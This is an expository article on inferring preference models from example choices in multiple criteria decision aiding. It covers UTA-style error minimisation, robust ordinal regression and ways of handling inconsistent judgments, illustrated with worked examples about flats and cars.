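# Inferring preferences from example choices, including inconsistent ones

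## Learning preferences from examples instead of asking for weights

Preference learning means building a mathematical model of what someone prefers. An analyst or a computer program can use the model to rank options the person has not looked at yet, recommend one of them, or decide on the person's behalf. To build the model, an analyst can ask the person to state its parameters, especially the weights of the various considerations. Alternatively, the analyst can collect examples of the person's judgment, such as choices between flats or past decisions on loan applications, and infer a model that would have produced the same judgments. Often the examples contradict each other or fit no model of the kind the analyst had in mind, and researchers disagree about what that means.

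Much of the vocabulary comes from multiple criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research concerned with decisions that involve conflicting considerations. The decision maker is the person whose preferences the model should capture. An alternative is an option that this person can choose, rank or put in a class, such as a flat, a car or a job applicant. A criterion is a scale on which each alternative has a score. Higher scores are better, except on criteria such as price, where lower is better. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, distinguish three tasks: choosing the best alternative, ranking the alternatives from best to worst, and sorting them into ordered classes such as "accept" and "reject".

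The scores alone determine few comparisons. One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing among five offices that differ in commuting time, access for clients, services, size and rent. Dominance ranks only one of the ten pairs of offices. For the other nine, the consultant has to judge how much of a gain on some criteria makes up for a loss on others.

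The usual way to record such judgments is an additive value function. Each criterion *i* has a function *uᵢ* of its own, which turns a score into a value and never falls as the score rises. The value of alternative *a* is the sum

U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + u₂(g₂(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a)),

where gᵢ(a) is the score of *a* on criterion *i*. The model puts *a* above *b* exactly when U(a) is greater than U(b). By convention the worst score on each criterion is worth 0, and an alternative with the best score on everything is worth 1. The curves are otherwise free, so a step from 1 to 2 can be worth far more than a step from 2 to 3. A weighted sum, k₁g₁(a) + … + kₙgₙ(a), is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and a single weight kᵢ describes each criterion.

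### Why weights are hard to state

In a weighted sum, a weight works as a rate of exchange between criteria, although it looks like a measure of importance. If someone choosing a flat gives quiet a weight of 2 and light a weight of 1, they must be willing to give up one point of quiet for two points of light, however quiet or light the flat already is. Stating weights therefore means fixing a rate for every pair of criteria, usually without a shared unit. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that each rate must also stay constant over the whole of both scales. They see a sign of the difficulty in Peter Fishburn's 1967 list of twenty-four methods for estimating additive utilities.

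An example from Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, shows how badly a constant rate can fit. A student with little money wants a sports car, and the analyst repeatedly asks what improvement in acceleration would justify paying €17,500 instead of €16,500. The student wants a full second for the extra €1,000 at the slow end of the scale, from 31 seconds down to 30, but only a fifth of a second among the faster cars. The rate changes by a factor of five along one criterion, so no single weight for acceleration can be right. A curve can represent this because its slope can vary, but tracing it takes a series of such questions for each criterion. The procedure has firm theory behind it, but practitioners seem to use it rarely because it requires so much effort from the client.

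Bouyssou and colleagues write that asking which criterion is more important "makes no sense", and Morton and Fasolo (2009) report in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* that they themselves refuse to answer such questions. This is partly because a criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it. If all the London flats on offer are cramped, space should get a small weight, however much the buyer cares about space in general. Direct ratings of importance hardly change with this range. In swing weighting, the analyst names the two ends of each scale and asks which jump is worth more. The resulting weights respond to the range somewhat more, but still not enough.

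Stated weights also shift with how the analyst lists the criteria. If the analyst splits "character" into the look of the neighbourhood and the look of the building, the total weight for character tends to go up. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list two more biases that are difficult to correct. People give similar weights to all objectives, and they give a stand-in measure more weight than the objective it stands for. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies twelve frequent mistakes in such judgments.

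### Judging whole alternatives

In direct elicitation, the decision maker supplies the parameters, such as weights. In indirect elicitation, the decision maker judges whole alternatives, and the analyst infers the parameters from these judgments, which are called decision examples. A decision example can compare two alternatives ("flat A over flat B"), assign one to a class ("flat A is acceptable"), compare strengths of preference ("A over B by more than C over D") or indicate a rank ("A belongs in the top 5 per cent"). Some examples can be collected without asking questions, for instance from a website's log of its customers' choices.

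Inferring parameters from examples is called preference disaggregation. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005) contrast it with the traditional approach, in which the analyst builds the formula and then applies it to the alternatives. UTA, a disaggregation method from the early 1980s, uses linear programming to find the curves uᵢ from a ranking of a few alternatives that the decision maker knows well.

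Greco and colleagues hold that giving examples takes less cognitive effort than giving weights. Hüllermeier and Słowiński cite psychological work from the 1970s in which people were more confident making decisions than explaining them. A buyer with no idea what a second of acceleration is worth in euros can still pick a car. The decision maker can also check whether the inferred model reproduces the original judgments. These arguments are plausible, but neither work measures the effort, and people may still give incoherent answers to easy questions.

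Researchers in machine learning face the same inverse problem under other names. A program observes a demonstration, which is behaviour such as a person driving a car, and tries to infer the reward function, which scores how good each state or action is for the agent. The demonstration corresponds to the decision example and the reward function to the value function. It is disputed whether there is a settled preference to recover before anyone asks.

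### Four kinds of inconsistency

A set of examples is inconsistent when no model of the assumed kind can reproduce all of them. Examples that are inconsistent for a weighted sum may therefore be consistent for an additive function whose terms can be curved.

For *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal and asked each fourteen questions. In each question, the respondent chose one of three cars, described by price, driving range, fuel cost per 100 kilometres and CO₂ emissions.

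The simplest kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. About 15 per cent of the respondents preferred a certain €27,000 car to a certain €24,000 car in one question and reversed that preference in a later one. Those two cars were the same in both questions, but the third car on offer was different. It was much more expensive than the €27,000 car in the earlier question and cheaper than it in the later one. These respondents may have avoided whichever car was the most expensive.

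A preference cycle involves at least three alternatives. Suppose a buyer picks car 1 from cars 1, 2 and 3, then car 2 from cars 2, 3 and 5, then car 5 from cars 1, 4 and 5. The buyer has put 1 above 2, 2 above 5, and 5 above 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that any value function, additive or otherwise, requires preferences that are complete (the decision maker can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*), so no assignment of numbers can reproduce a cycle. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle either, so when an analyst asks only for a ranking, the absence of cycles in the data is not evidence that preferences are transitive.

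People can also violate transitivity without being careless. Bouyssou and colleagues recall the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's example of a coffee drinker who is indifferent between two cups that differ by one grain of sugar. A thousand such steps lead from an unsweetened cup to a sweet one, and the drinker clearly prefers one of those two to the other.

A decision maker violates dominance by ranking an alternative below one that it dominates, or by putting it in a worse class. Four of the fourteen car questions contained a dominated car. Someone who ticked boxes at random would have about an 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of these cars. Eight of the 128 respondents picked at least one. Dias and colleagues left those eight out of the analysis because they may have answered at random or misread whether higher or lower values were better. Other studies they cite found violation rates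 from 5 to almost 18 per cent.

A set of examples can be free of reversals, cycles and violations of dominance and still not fit the assumed model. For additive functions, the usual cause is a violation of a condition that Bouyssou and colleagues call preference independence. If two alternatives have the same score on some criterion, changing that shared score must not change their order, because the same amount enters both sums and cancels out. Reasonable people break this rule. In the examples of Bouyssou and Pirlot, a gourmet wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and someone who likes variety wants steak tomorrow after pizza today, but pizza tomorrow after steak today. Many decision analysts reply that such failures nearly always come from a poor choice of criteria, and that variety, for instance, should have been a criterion. They may well be right, but an analyst who has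 only a record of past choices cannot always add a criterion.

Of the 120 car buyers who remained in the study, 43 gave answers that an additive function reproduces without error. For 68 of the other 77, the misfit came from a plain reversal, the simplest kind of inconsistency. The remaining nine had preferences that the additive model could not represent. These proportions may not hold in other settings, because the sample was young and mostly male, there were only four criteria, and a model with flexible curves has few chances to fail in subtler ways on fourteen questions.

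### Eight flats

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a decision maker scores flats from 1 to 3 on quiet, light and closeness to work. They rank four of the flats and, in a separate task, sort four others into acceptable and unacceptable.

| Flat | Quiet | Light | Closeness | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1st of four |
| S | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2nd of four |
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3rd of four |
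| Q | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4th of four |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | accept |
| T | 2 | 2 | 2 | accept |
| W | 3 | 2 | 2 | reject |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | reject |

Take the ranking first, and write *q*, *l* and *c* for the value functions of quiet, light and closeness. If an additive function puts R over S, then

q(1) + l(3) + c(3) > q(3) + l(1) + c(3).

The term c(3) stands on both sides and drops out, which leaves l(3) − l(1) > q(3) − q(1). Going from 1 to 3 on light must be worth more than going from 1 to 3 on quiet. If the same function puts P over Q, then

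q(3) + l(1) + c(1) > q(1) + l(3) + c(1),

and after c(1) drops out, q(3) − q(1) > l(3) − l(1). Now the gain in quiet must be worth more than the gain in light. Both inequalities cannot hold, so no additive value function fits the ranking.

The proof uses only the values at the two ends of each scale, so changing the shape of the curves between them cannot help. Greco and colleagues list dividing the curves more finely as one option when no additive function fits, but it would not work here. Multiplying three positive values instead of adding them also fails, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the same argument applies.

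Yet the ranking contains no cycle, and it respects dominance wherever dominance applies (S over P, R over Q). Assigning the four flats 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference gives a valid value function. But the ranking violates preference independence. The decision maker favours light when choosing between R and S, which are both close to work, but favours quiet when choosing between P and Q, which have the same scores as S and R respectively except that they are far away. The ranking alone is not enough to tell whether the decision maker has a reason for this or one of the answers was a slip.

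The sorting task contains a harder conflict. W has the same light and closeness as T and is quieter, so W dominates T, but the decision maker accepts T and rejects W. Any model in which a better score never counts against a flat must give W at least as high a value as T, so no cut-off can accept T and reject W. A more flexible formula does not help if it keeps that property. Hüllermeier and Słowiński name two possible sources of such a conflict. The description may lack something that mattered to the decision maker (damp walls in W, say), or the decision maker may have hesitated or had unstable preferences.

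Analysts and researchers read conflicts of this sort in six ways:

- The examples contain error, and the right model is the one that misses them by least, as in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025), where a minimum error above zero marks the examples as inconsistent and the function with that minimum is the solution.
- The decision maker has made statements that cannot all stand, and should look at them again and decide which to change.
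- The conflict is information that belongs in the model, so that, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński argue, the analyst should present cases like T and W as uncertain patterns instead of removing them or averaging them away.
- Choice is partly random, so the better flat wins more often than the worse one without winning every time, and an occasional reversal is only to be expected.
- The decision maker has fallen into a bias, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the one that a formal norm prescribes, or acts on a false belief, such as a mistaken idea of how noisy a street is.
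- The examples come from different people, or from one person in different circumstances, as in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026), where a Traveler and a Commuter give unlabelled answers about cars and a driving range of 200 kilometres is poor for the Traveler but already reasonable for the Commuter.

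## Inconsistency as error to be made as small as possible

Someone choosing a flat may have something close to a single value function but apply it unevenly. They misread a score, get tired after the tenth comparison, or waver between two flats they like about equally. Some of their examples then contradict others, even though the function itself is sound. An analyst can treat such examples as noisy measurements and take the value function that fits them most closely as the best estimate. In *UTA Methods*, Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis (2016) accordingly look for value functions that are "as consistent as possible" with the decision maker's overall preferences.

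Treating inconsistency as error lets an analyst keep the usable answers of people who contradict themselves. Most of the Portuguese car buyers whose answers no additive function could reproduce had reversed a preference between the same two cars. No model that gives each car one fixed value can match both answers, but discarding these people would lose about a dozen usable answers from each. A perfect fit is also not always desirable. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* points out that some examples may be noise even when all of them are consistent with each other. A function fitted to the noise will predict new cases worse, so it can be better to leave a few examples unreproduced on purpose.

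### The UTA method

Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published the best-known method of this kind, UTA (short for *utilités additives*), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982). Its linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, turns the decision maker's ranking, which may contain ties, into value curves as follows:

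1. The analyst cuts the scale of each criterion into equal segments. The unknowns are the values at the breakpoints, where the segments meet or end. Straight lines join them, so a flat that scores halfway between two breakpoints gets a value halfway between theirs.
2. The usual conditions on an additive value function apply: no curve may fall (monotonicity), and total values run from 0 to 1 (normalisation). The value at the top of a curve is therefore the weight of that criterion.
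3. Each ranked alternative *a* has an error term σ(a), zero or positive, which corrects its value: U′(a) = U(a) + σ(a).
4. If the decision maker ranks *a* just above *b*, then U′(a) − U′(b) must be at least δ, a small positive number such as 0.05. If they tie, U′(a) must equal U′(b). Without the gap δ, a tie in the model would count as reproducing a preference.
5. The program chooses the breakpoint values and the errors so that the total error, F = Σσ(a), is as small as possible.

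If F is zero, the function reproduces the whole ranking. If F is above zero, no additive function with these breakpoints and this gap can do so. Greco and colleagues list three options for that case, besides adding breakpoints. The analyst can accept the imperfect function, which is what the error view recommends. The analyst can also ask the decision maker to revise the ranking, or search among functions whose total error is slightly above the minimum for one that orders the alternatives better.

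The original error term can only raise an alternative's value, which sometimes makes the total error larger than necessary. Suppose the decision maker ranks three flats first, second and third, and a function assigns them values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. Only the third flat is out of place. But if corrections can only go up, the second flat has to rise to 0.75 and the first to 0.80, a total error of 0.45. Lowering the third flat to 0.45 would give a total error of 0.25.

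Siskos and Yannacopoulos removed this defect in 1985 with UTASTAR, which gives each alternative two errors, one for overestimation and one for underestimation:

U′(a) = U(a) − σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a).

The program minimises the sum of both kinds of error. According to *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* (Siskos, 2018), UTASTAR needed fewer computing steps than UTA in experiments, left smaller errors and produced rankings closer to the original ones.

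### One ranking, many functions

Usually, more than one function achieves the minimum error. Siskos gives the example of a commuter who ranks five ways of getting to work: a suburban train first, two metro routes tied for second, then a bus, and a taxi last. The criteria are price, journey time and the chance of a seat. With δ = 0.05, the total error is zero, so the examples are consistent. But the functions that achieve this differ greatly. Price carries 94 per cent of the total weight in one function but only 5 per cent in another, where journey time carries the other 95.

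Both functions reproduce everything the commuter said, but the difference between them matters when the commuter considers something new. Suppose there are two coaches without free seats, one costing 2 and taking 40 minutes, the other costing 30 and taking 10 minutes. The first function assigns 0.94 to the cheap coach and 0.04 to the fast one, while the second assigns them 0.05 and 0.95.

UTASTAR therefore ends by checking optimal and near-optimal solutions. It keeps the total error at or just above its minimum and finds three functions: one that gives as much weight as possible to price, one to time and one to comfort. The final answer is the average of the three. For the commuter, it puts 0.51 on price, 0.34 on time and 0.15 on comfort. This average still fits the ranking, but the examples give no basis for choosing among the functions behind it, and there is no particular reason to think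 that the average is the commuter's own function.

Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, met the same problem when they studied how to rank Belgian road projects. They suggest choosing the function that makes the smallest difference between ranked projects as large as possible, which leaves far fewer candidates. They also observe that when the minimum error is above zero, a function with a larger error may rank the alternatives better. This is a difficulty for the view that the function with the smallest error is the best estimate. Greco and colleagues consider any choice of a single function arbitrary and work with all the functions that fit.

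### The four flats

The ranking R, S, P, Q from the flats example has no perfect additive model. Let *q*, *l* and *c* now stand for the weights of quiet, light and closeness to work, so that q + l + c = 1. The four flats have only the lowest and highest scores, and their values are

U(R) = l + c,  U(S) = q + c,  U(P) = q,  U(Q) = l.

Let d = q − l be quiet's advantage over light. Then U(R) − U(S) is −d, and U(P) − U(Q) is d. Both differences have to reach the minimum gap of 0.05, so the first needs a correction of 0.05 + d and the second a correction of 0.05 − d. When d is between −0.05 and 0.05, these add up to 0.10. Outside that range, one pair needs no correction but the other needs more than 0.10 by itself. The smallest total error is therefore 0.10, and every d in the range achieves it, provided that closeness is worth at least 0.05, which keeps S far enough ahead of P.

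Three of the best solutions, all with a weight of 0.40 on closeness, look like this:

| Quiet | Light | U(R) | U(S) | U(P) | U(Q) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.275 | 0.325 | lower Q by 0.10 |
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.300 | raise R by 0.05, lower Q by 0.05 |
| 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.325 | 0.275 | raise R by 0.10 |

All three functions treat R and S as nearly equal, and likewise P and Q. UTASTAR's average gives quiet and light exactly the same weight, 0.317. But the decision maker may have felt strongly about both choices. If they really do prefer light near work and quiet elsewhere, they will easily choose between two new flats near work that differ only in light and quiet, while the model scores them almost equally. Nothing in the output shows that the inconsistency comes from closeness to work. The errors don't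 help locate the cause either, because they fall on Q alone, on R alone or on both, depending on which solution the software returns.

The size of the error is no better guide, because in this example it is always twice the gap δ. An analyst who sets δ to 0.01 gets a total error of 0.02 from the same ranking. Beuthe and Scannella note that δ can influence the solution and advise starting with a low value, but a low value makes a stable pattern look like a trivial slip.

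The sorting task gives an even odder result. UTADIS, the version of UTA for sorting, fits a value function and a cut-off between the classes. The decision maker accepted T and rejected W, although W is quieter and otherwise the same. The program can make the curve for quiet level between 2 and 3, so that T and W have equal values, and put the cut-off at that value. If rejected flats have to lie 0.05 below the cut-off, the total error is 0.05. A plain violation of dominance therefore produces half as much error as a ranking that a reasonable person could defend.

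It also matters how the analyst measures nearness. Siskos lists a variant that minimises the number of pairs the model puts in the wrong order, which amounts to maximising Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If quiet leads light by at least 0.05, and closeness outweighs that lead by at least 0.05, the model gets only one of the six pairs wrong, R and S. If light leads quiet by at least 0.05, it gets only P and Q wrong. With a smaller lead either way, both pairs fall short of the required gap. Counting pairs therefore rules out the near-indifference that the total error favours, and the two measures agree only where the lead is exactly 0.05. Which model is nearest depends on the measure as well as on the decision maker's examples. Assuming that the inconsistencies are random slips does not settle which measure to use, though a probabilistic model of error would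 at least make that choice explicit.

### Smoother curves and fewer criteria

Later versions mostly still minimize error but change the set of functions. Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016), in *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*, object to the kinks in UTA's curves. The analyst usually fixes the breakpoints in advance, and a sudden change of slope there may not reflect how the decision maker thinks, so the model can be unconvincing even if it fits the example choices.

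They also show that curves with too rigid a shape can fail to reproduce a ranking. Alternatives *a* and *b* score (100, 0) and (0, 100) on two criteria and tie for first place. Alternative *c*, with (25, 75), ranks next, and *d*, with (75, 25), ranks last. If both curves are single straight lines, the tie between *a* and *b* forces equal weights, and all four alternatives get a value of 0.5. With cubic polynomials, the values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33, as the ranking requires. More line segments would also have worked here, but for any fixed set of breakpoints one can construct a similar ranking that the segments cannot reproduce.

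The technical difficulty is to find a polynomial that never falls. UTA-poly requires the slope of each curve to be non-negative over the whole scale, from the worst score v₁ to the best score v₂. By a theorem of Hilbert's, this holds exactly when the slope has the form

(x − v₁) · s(x) + (v₂ − x) · t(x),

where *s* and *t* are sums of squared polynomials. A computer can enforce this with semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns include matrices. UTA-splines joins several polynomials end to end, usually so that slope and curvature do not jump where they meet. UTA is the special case in which every piece is a straight line.

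Smoother curves can remove an inconsistency that arose only because the old curves were not flexible enough. But the total error for the four flats stays at 0.10 even with smoother curves.

More flexible curves also bring a risk of overfitting, which means matching the examples closely and predicting new cases badly. The 2025 regularisation method deals with this by charging for complexity. It minimises

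C × (total error) + p × φ + (number of criteria used),

where φ limits how much the rise in value can change from one segment of a curve to the next, and is zero when every curve is a straight line. The charge for each criterion rests on the idea that people faced with many criteria attend to only a few. The analyst sets the constants *C* and *p*. A large *C* puts fit first, and a very small one can leave a single criterion in the model. One suggestion is to show the decision maker the results for several values of *C* and let them pick, although sparing people the choice of parameters was a large part of the case for learning from examples.

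On the four flats, the charge favours a function that counts only closeness to work. This function gives R and S a value of 1 and P and Q a value of 0. Raising R by 0.05 and lowering Q by 0.05 repairs the ranking, so the function reaches the minimum error of 0.10 with one criterion and a straight line. No other function can score better, whatever positive values *C* and *p* take. The analyst would conclude that the decision maker ignores quiet and light. But R and S are equally close to work, and so are P and Q, so quiet and light are the only recorded grounds on which the decision maker could have told the flats in each pair apart.

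Even consistent examples may provide little evidence of which criteria matter. In the method's illustration, an expert makes eight comparisons among ten hypothetical suppliers, described by ten criteria. With five segments per curve, seventeen sets of two to four criteria reproduce all eight comparisons, and each set needs all of its criteria to do so. Pollution appears in thirteen of the sets, but no criterion appears in all of them, and each of the ten appears in at least three. The method treats frequent appearance as a sign that the expert relied on a criterion, but it may equally mean that the criterion happens to separate these particular suppliers well.

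### Contradiction or misfit

A single total cannot distinguish someone who contradicts themselves from someone whose preferences are not additive. Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, measure the two things separately. The decision maker picks the best alternative B and the worst alternative W from a small reference set. On a scale from 1 to 9, they then say how many times as good B is as each other alternative *i*, written a(B,i), and how many times as good each *i* is as W, written a(i,W). A linear program looks for the additive function that makes the largest of the deviations

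|U(B) − a(B,i) · U(i)| and |U(i) − a(i,W) · U(W)|

as small as possible. The result, ξ*, measures compatibility, or how well the answers fit an additive function with the chosen breakpoints. Consistency concerns the answers alone. If B is twice as good as *i*, and *i* is four times as good as W, then B should be eight times as good as W. In general, a(B,i) × a(i,W) should equal a(B,W), whatever the model.

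Brunelli and colleagues tried this with an expert on the logistics performance of European countries. The expert rated Estonia 4 times as good as Latvia and 5 times as good as Greece, which puts Latvia ahead of Greece. But the expert also rated Latvia 3 times as good as Moldova and Greece 4 times as good as Moldova, which puts Greece ahead. The overall consistency ratio was 0.214, below the accepted limit of 0.284. A separate check on the ranking implied by the ratings found the conflict, and the expert then revised the ratings so that Latvia and Greece came out equal.

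UTASTAR fitted the resulting ranking with zero error, and Brunelli and colleagues argue that it would have missed the contradiction. This is true almost by definition, since a ranking can contain only one order of Latvia and Greece, and the expert had already chosen one. A total error of zero can therefore partly reflect how the analyst asked the question.

The distinction also helps with the flats. Suppose the decision maker says that R is 8 times as good as Q, S is 4 times as good as Q and P is twice as good as Q, and that R is twice as good as S and 4 times as good as P. Multiplying the ratios from R to Q through either S or P gives 8, so the answers are perfectly consistent. But an additive function requires U(R) − U(S) to equal U(Q) − U(P), and these ratios make the first difference positive and the second negative. The best achievable ξ* is 0.67, on a scale where the best possible flat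 is worth 1, compared with 0.03 for the logistics expert's revised answers. Perfect consistency with such poor compatibility would give an analyst good reason to suspect the additive form and not to change the decision maker's judgments.

However, Brunelli and colleagues acknowledge that rating whole alternatives in this way often takes more thought than comparing levels of a criterion, and they offer a version that accepts ranges such as "3 to 4 times". The meaning of "twice as good" is also unclear, because zero is only the value of the worst scores on the chosen scales. If the analyst extends a scale to include a worse flat, the ratios between the others can change although nobody's preferences have. ξ* also depends on the number of breakpoints. Adding more improves the fit but risks overfitting, and Brunelli and colleagues call it debatable whether the analyst should minimise ξ* at all.

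## Inconsistency as a conflict for the decision maker to settle

Minimising error resolves a contradiction without consulting the person who produced it. On the four flats, UTA gives quiet and light nearly equal weights, and the decision maker never learns that putting R over S clashes with putting P over Q. Often the analyst could ask them about the clash. The decision maker may have misread a score or changed their mind halfway through, and would be glad to correct the answer. Or they may stand by both judgments, and then the model has to change.

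On this view, the decision maker gives examples as part of an ongoing exchange with the analyst, and a contradiction shows them what to reconsider. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, use the decision maker's reaction to a contradiction to identify its cause. Decision makers who have made a mistake will acknowledge it and revise an example, but they will refuse if the model cannot express their preferences. The minimum error could not distinguish these two cases in the flats example, but the decision maker can if the analyst first shows them which judgments conflict.

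### Keeping every function that fits

To react sensibly, decision makers need to know which conclusions follow from their own answers. UTA mixes these with conclusions that follow from its choice of one function among many. Robust ordinal regression, which Greco and colleagues introduced, keeps every additive value function that reproduces the examples and reports the conclusions that hold for all of them. Decision makers can limit their comparisons to pairs they feel sure about instead of giving a full ranking.

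Hüllermeier and Słowiński write the conditions on the value function U as follows:

- U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε for every pair in which the decision maker prefers *a* to *b*;
- U(a) = U(b) for every tie;
- U(a) − U(b) ≥ U(c) − U(d) + ε wherever the decision maker prefers *a* to *b* more strongly than *c* to *d*;
- the usual monotonicity and normalisation.

The unknowns are the values of the scores that occur, so the analyst does not have to choose breakpoints or assume anything about the shape of the curves between those scores. A linear program then maximizes ε, the smallest margin by which the function reproduces any of the example preferences. The program computes this margin, whereas in UTA the analyst had to fix the corresponding gap, δ, in advance. If the maximum, ε*, is above zero, at least one additive function fits all the examples. If ε* is zero or negative, or the conditions have no solution,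 no additive function fits them all.

When some functions do fit, an alternative *a* is necessarily preferred to *b* if U(a) ≥ U(b) in every fitting function, and possibly preferred if U(a) ≥ U(b) in at least one. Both relations allow ties. To test for necessary preference, the analyst adds the condition U(b) ≥ U(a) + ε and maximises ε again. If the maximum is not above zero, no fitting function puts *b* ahead, so the preference for *a* is necessary. To test for possible preference, the analyst adds U(a) ≥ U(b) instead, and the preference is possible if ε can still be positive. Greco and colleagues originally fixed ε at a tiny value and computed the smallest and largest possible difference U(a) − U(b). In that version, the preference is necessary if the smallest difference is at least zero, and possible if the largest is.

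### The flats without R over S

If the decision maker sets aside R over S, five of the six comparisons in the ranking remain: R over P, R over Q, S over P, S over Q and P over Q. Let *q*, *l* and *c* stand for the values of a top score on quiet, light and closeness. P over Q requires *q* to be greater than *l*, and R over P requires *l* + *c* to be greater than *q*. The other three comparisons then follow.

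Suppose two new flats score (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) for quiet, light and closeness to work. They are equally close, so the comparison depends only on whether *q* is greater than *l*, and the preference for P over Q implies that it is. The quieter flat is therefore necessarily preferred, although the decision maker has never judged a flat at that distance from work.

The flats (2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) are another matter. Their order depends on whether a middling score for quiet is worth more than a top score for light. The examples say nothing about middling quiet, which can be worth anything from 0 to *q*. Each flat is possibly preferred to the other, and neither is necessarily preferred. The linear programs give these margins:

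| Condition added to the five comparisons | Largest ε | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | Some additive function fits |
| R beats S by ε | 0 | No additive function fits all six |
| (1, 3, 2) beats (3, 1, 2) by ε | 0 | (3, 1, 2) is necessarily preferred |
| (1, 3, 1) beats (2, 1, 1) by ε | 1/5 | (2, 1, 1) is not necessarily preferred |
| (2, 1, 1) beats (1, 3, 1) by ε | 1/3 | (1, 3, 1) is not necessarily preferred |

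The function with the largest margin shows only that a fitting function exists, and it may not be the decision maker's own. In the first row it has *q* = 1/3, *l* = 0 and *c* = 2/3, so it gives light no value.

Before the decision maker has given any examples, necessary preference is the same as dominance, and nearly every other preference is possible. Each new comparison that dominance does not already settle adds to the necessary preferences and removes some of the possible ones. Necessary preference is transitive but usually leaves some pairs undecided, while possible preference covers every pair but need not be transitive. For example, (1, 3, 1) is possibly preferred to (2, 1, 1), which is possibly preferred to P, since middling quiet may be worth as much as top quiet. But (1, 3, 1) is flat Q, which every fitting function ranks below P.

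So many open pairs may frustrate a decision maker who wants a full ranking, but each open pair is a good one to ask about next, because either answer will rule out some of the remaining functions.

### Counting functions and tracing conclusions

Analysts who want to know more than whether a preference is possible can sample the functions that fit the examples. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a procedure that draws these functions at random and counts how often *a* ranks ahead of *b*, or how often *a* ranks first. Robust ordinal regression assigns no probabilities to the functions, so sampling needs an extra assumption, usually that all of them are equally likely.

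That assumption is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on which unknowns the analyst includes. Take (2, 1, 1) against (1, 3, 1), and suppose the only unknowns are the values of middling and top quiet, top light and top closeness. If every fitting combination is equally likely, the quieter flat ranks higher in exactly half of them. If the analyst also includes the values of middling light and middling closeness, scores that neither flat has, that share falls to 40 per cent. Adding these two unknowns gives more weight to functions in which light and closeness are worth a lot, because such functions allow more possible values for the middling scores. The share changes even though the decision maker has given no new information, so a figure of this kind should not be treated as the probability that they prefer the flat.

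Tracing a conclusion back to the answers that support it is safer. Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues (2014), in *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting*, define a preferential reduct as a set of examples that together make a conclusion necessary, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. The reduct for preferring (3, 1, 2) to (1, 3, 2) contains only P over Q, so a decision maker who dislikes that conclusion knows which answer to look at again.

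Their larger illustration ranks 24 countries in Asia and Australasia on five aspects of democracy, with a straight-line value function for each. An imagined decision maker makes five comparisons:

1. Japan over South Korea
2. Fiji over Thailand
3. the Philippines over Mongolia
4. Indonesia over Malaysia
5. Kyrgyzstan over Kazakhstan

It follows that Papua New Guinea is necessarily preferred to Malaysia. Dominance alone would not show this, because Malaysia scores higher on political culture. To find a reduct, the analyst removes the comparisons one at a time and puts each back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Comparisons 1, 3 and 5 go back in, while 2 and 4 stay out. The conclusion therefore rests on three comparisons, none of which involves either country.

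A single pass of this kind finds one reduct, but a conclusion can have several, and an analyst who shows only one may give the impression that the conclusion depends on it alone. Reducts can also explain ranges of ranks. Before any comparisons, the Philippines could rank anywhere from 5th to 23rd. The five comparisons narrow this to between 5th and 8th, and comparisons 2, 3 and 5 are enough to do so. Kadziński and colleagues also look for constructs, the largest sets of examples that would leave a now impossible conclusion possible. A decision maker can use them to see how much they would have to give up to get a different result.

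### Finding the conflict

All of this assumes that some function fits the examples. If none does, the analyst has to find the examples responsible. A minimal conflict is a set of examples that no function fits, but where removing any one example would let some function fit the others. A minimal repair is a set of examples whose removal makes the rest consistent, where removing only some of them would not. The ranking of the flats contains one minimal conflict, between preferring R to S and preferring P to Q, so it has two minimal repairs, removing the first preference or removing the second. If there are several conflicts, a repair must remove at least one example from each.

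Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003) give two ways to list the minimal repairs in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*. They assume that the decision maker adds statements one at a time and that the latest one caused the inconsistency. Withdrawing that statement always restores consistency, so the task is to find the other repairs.

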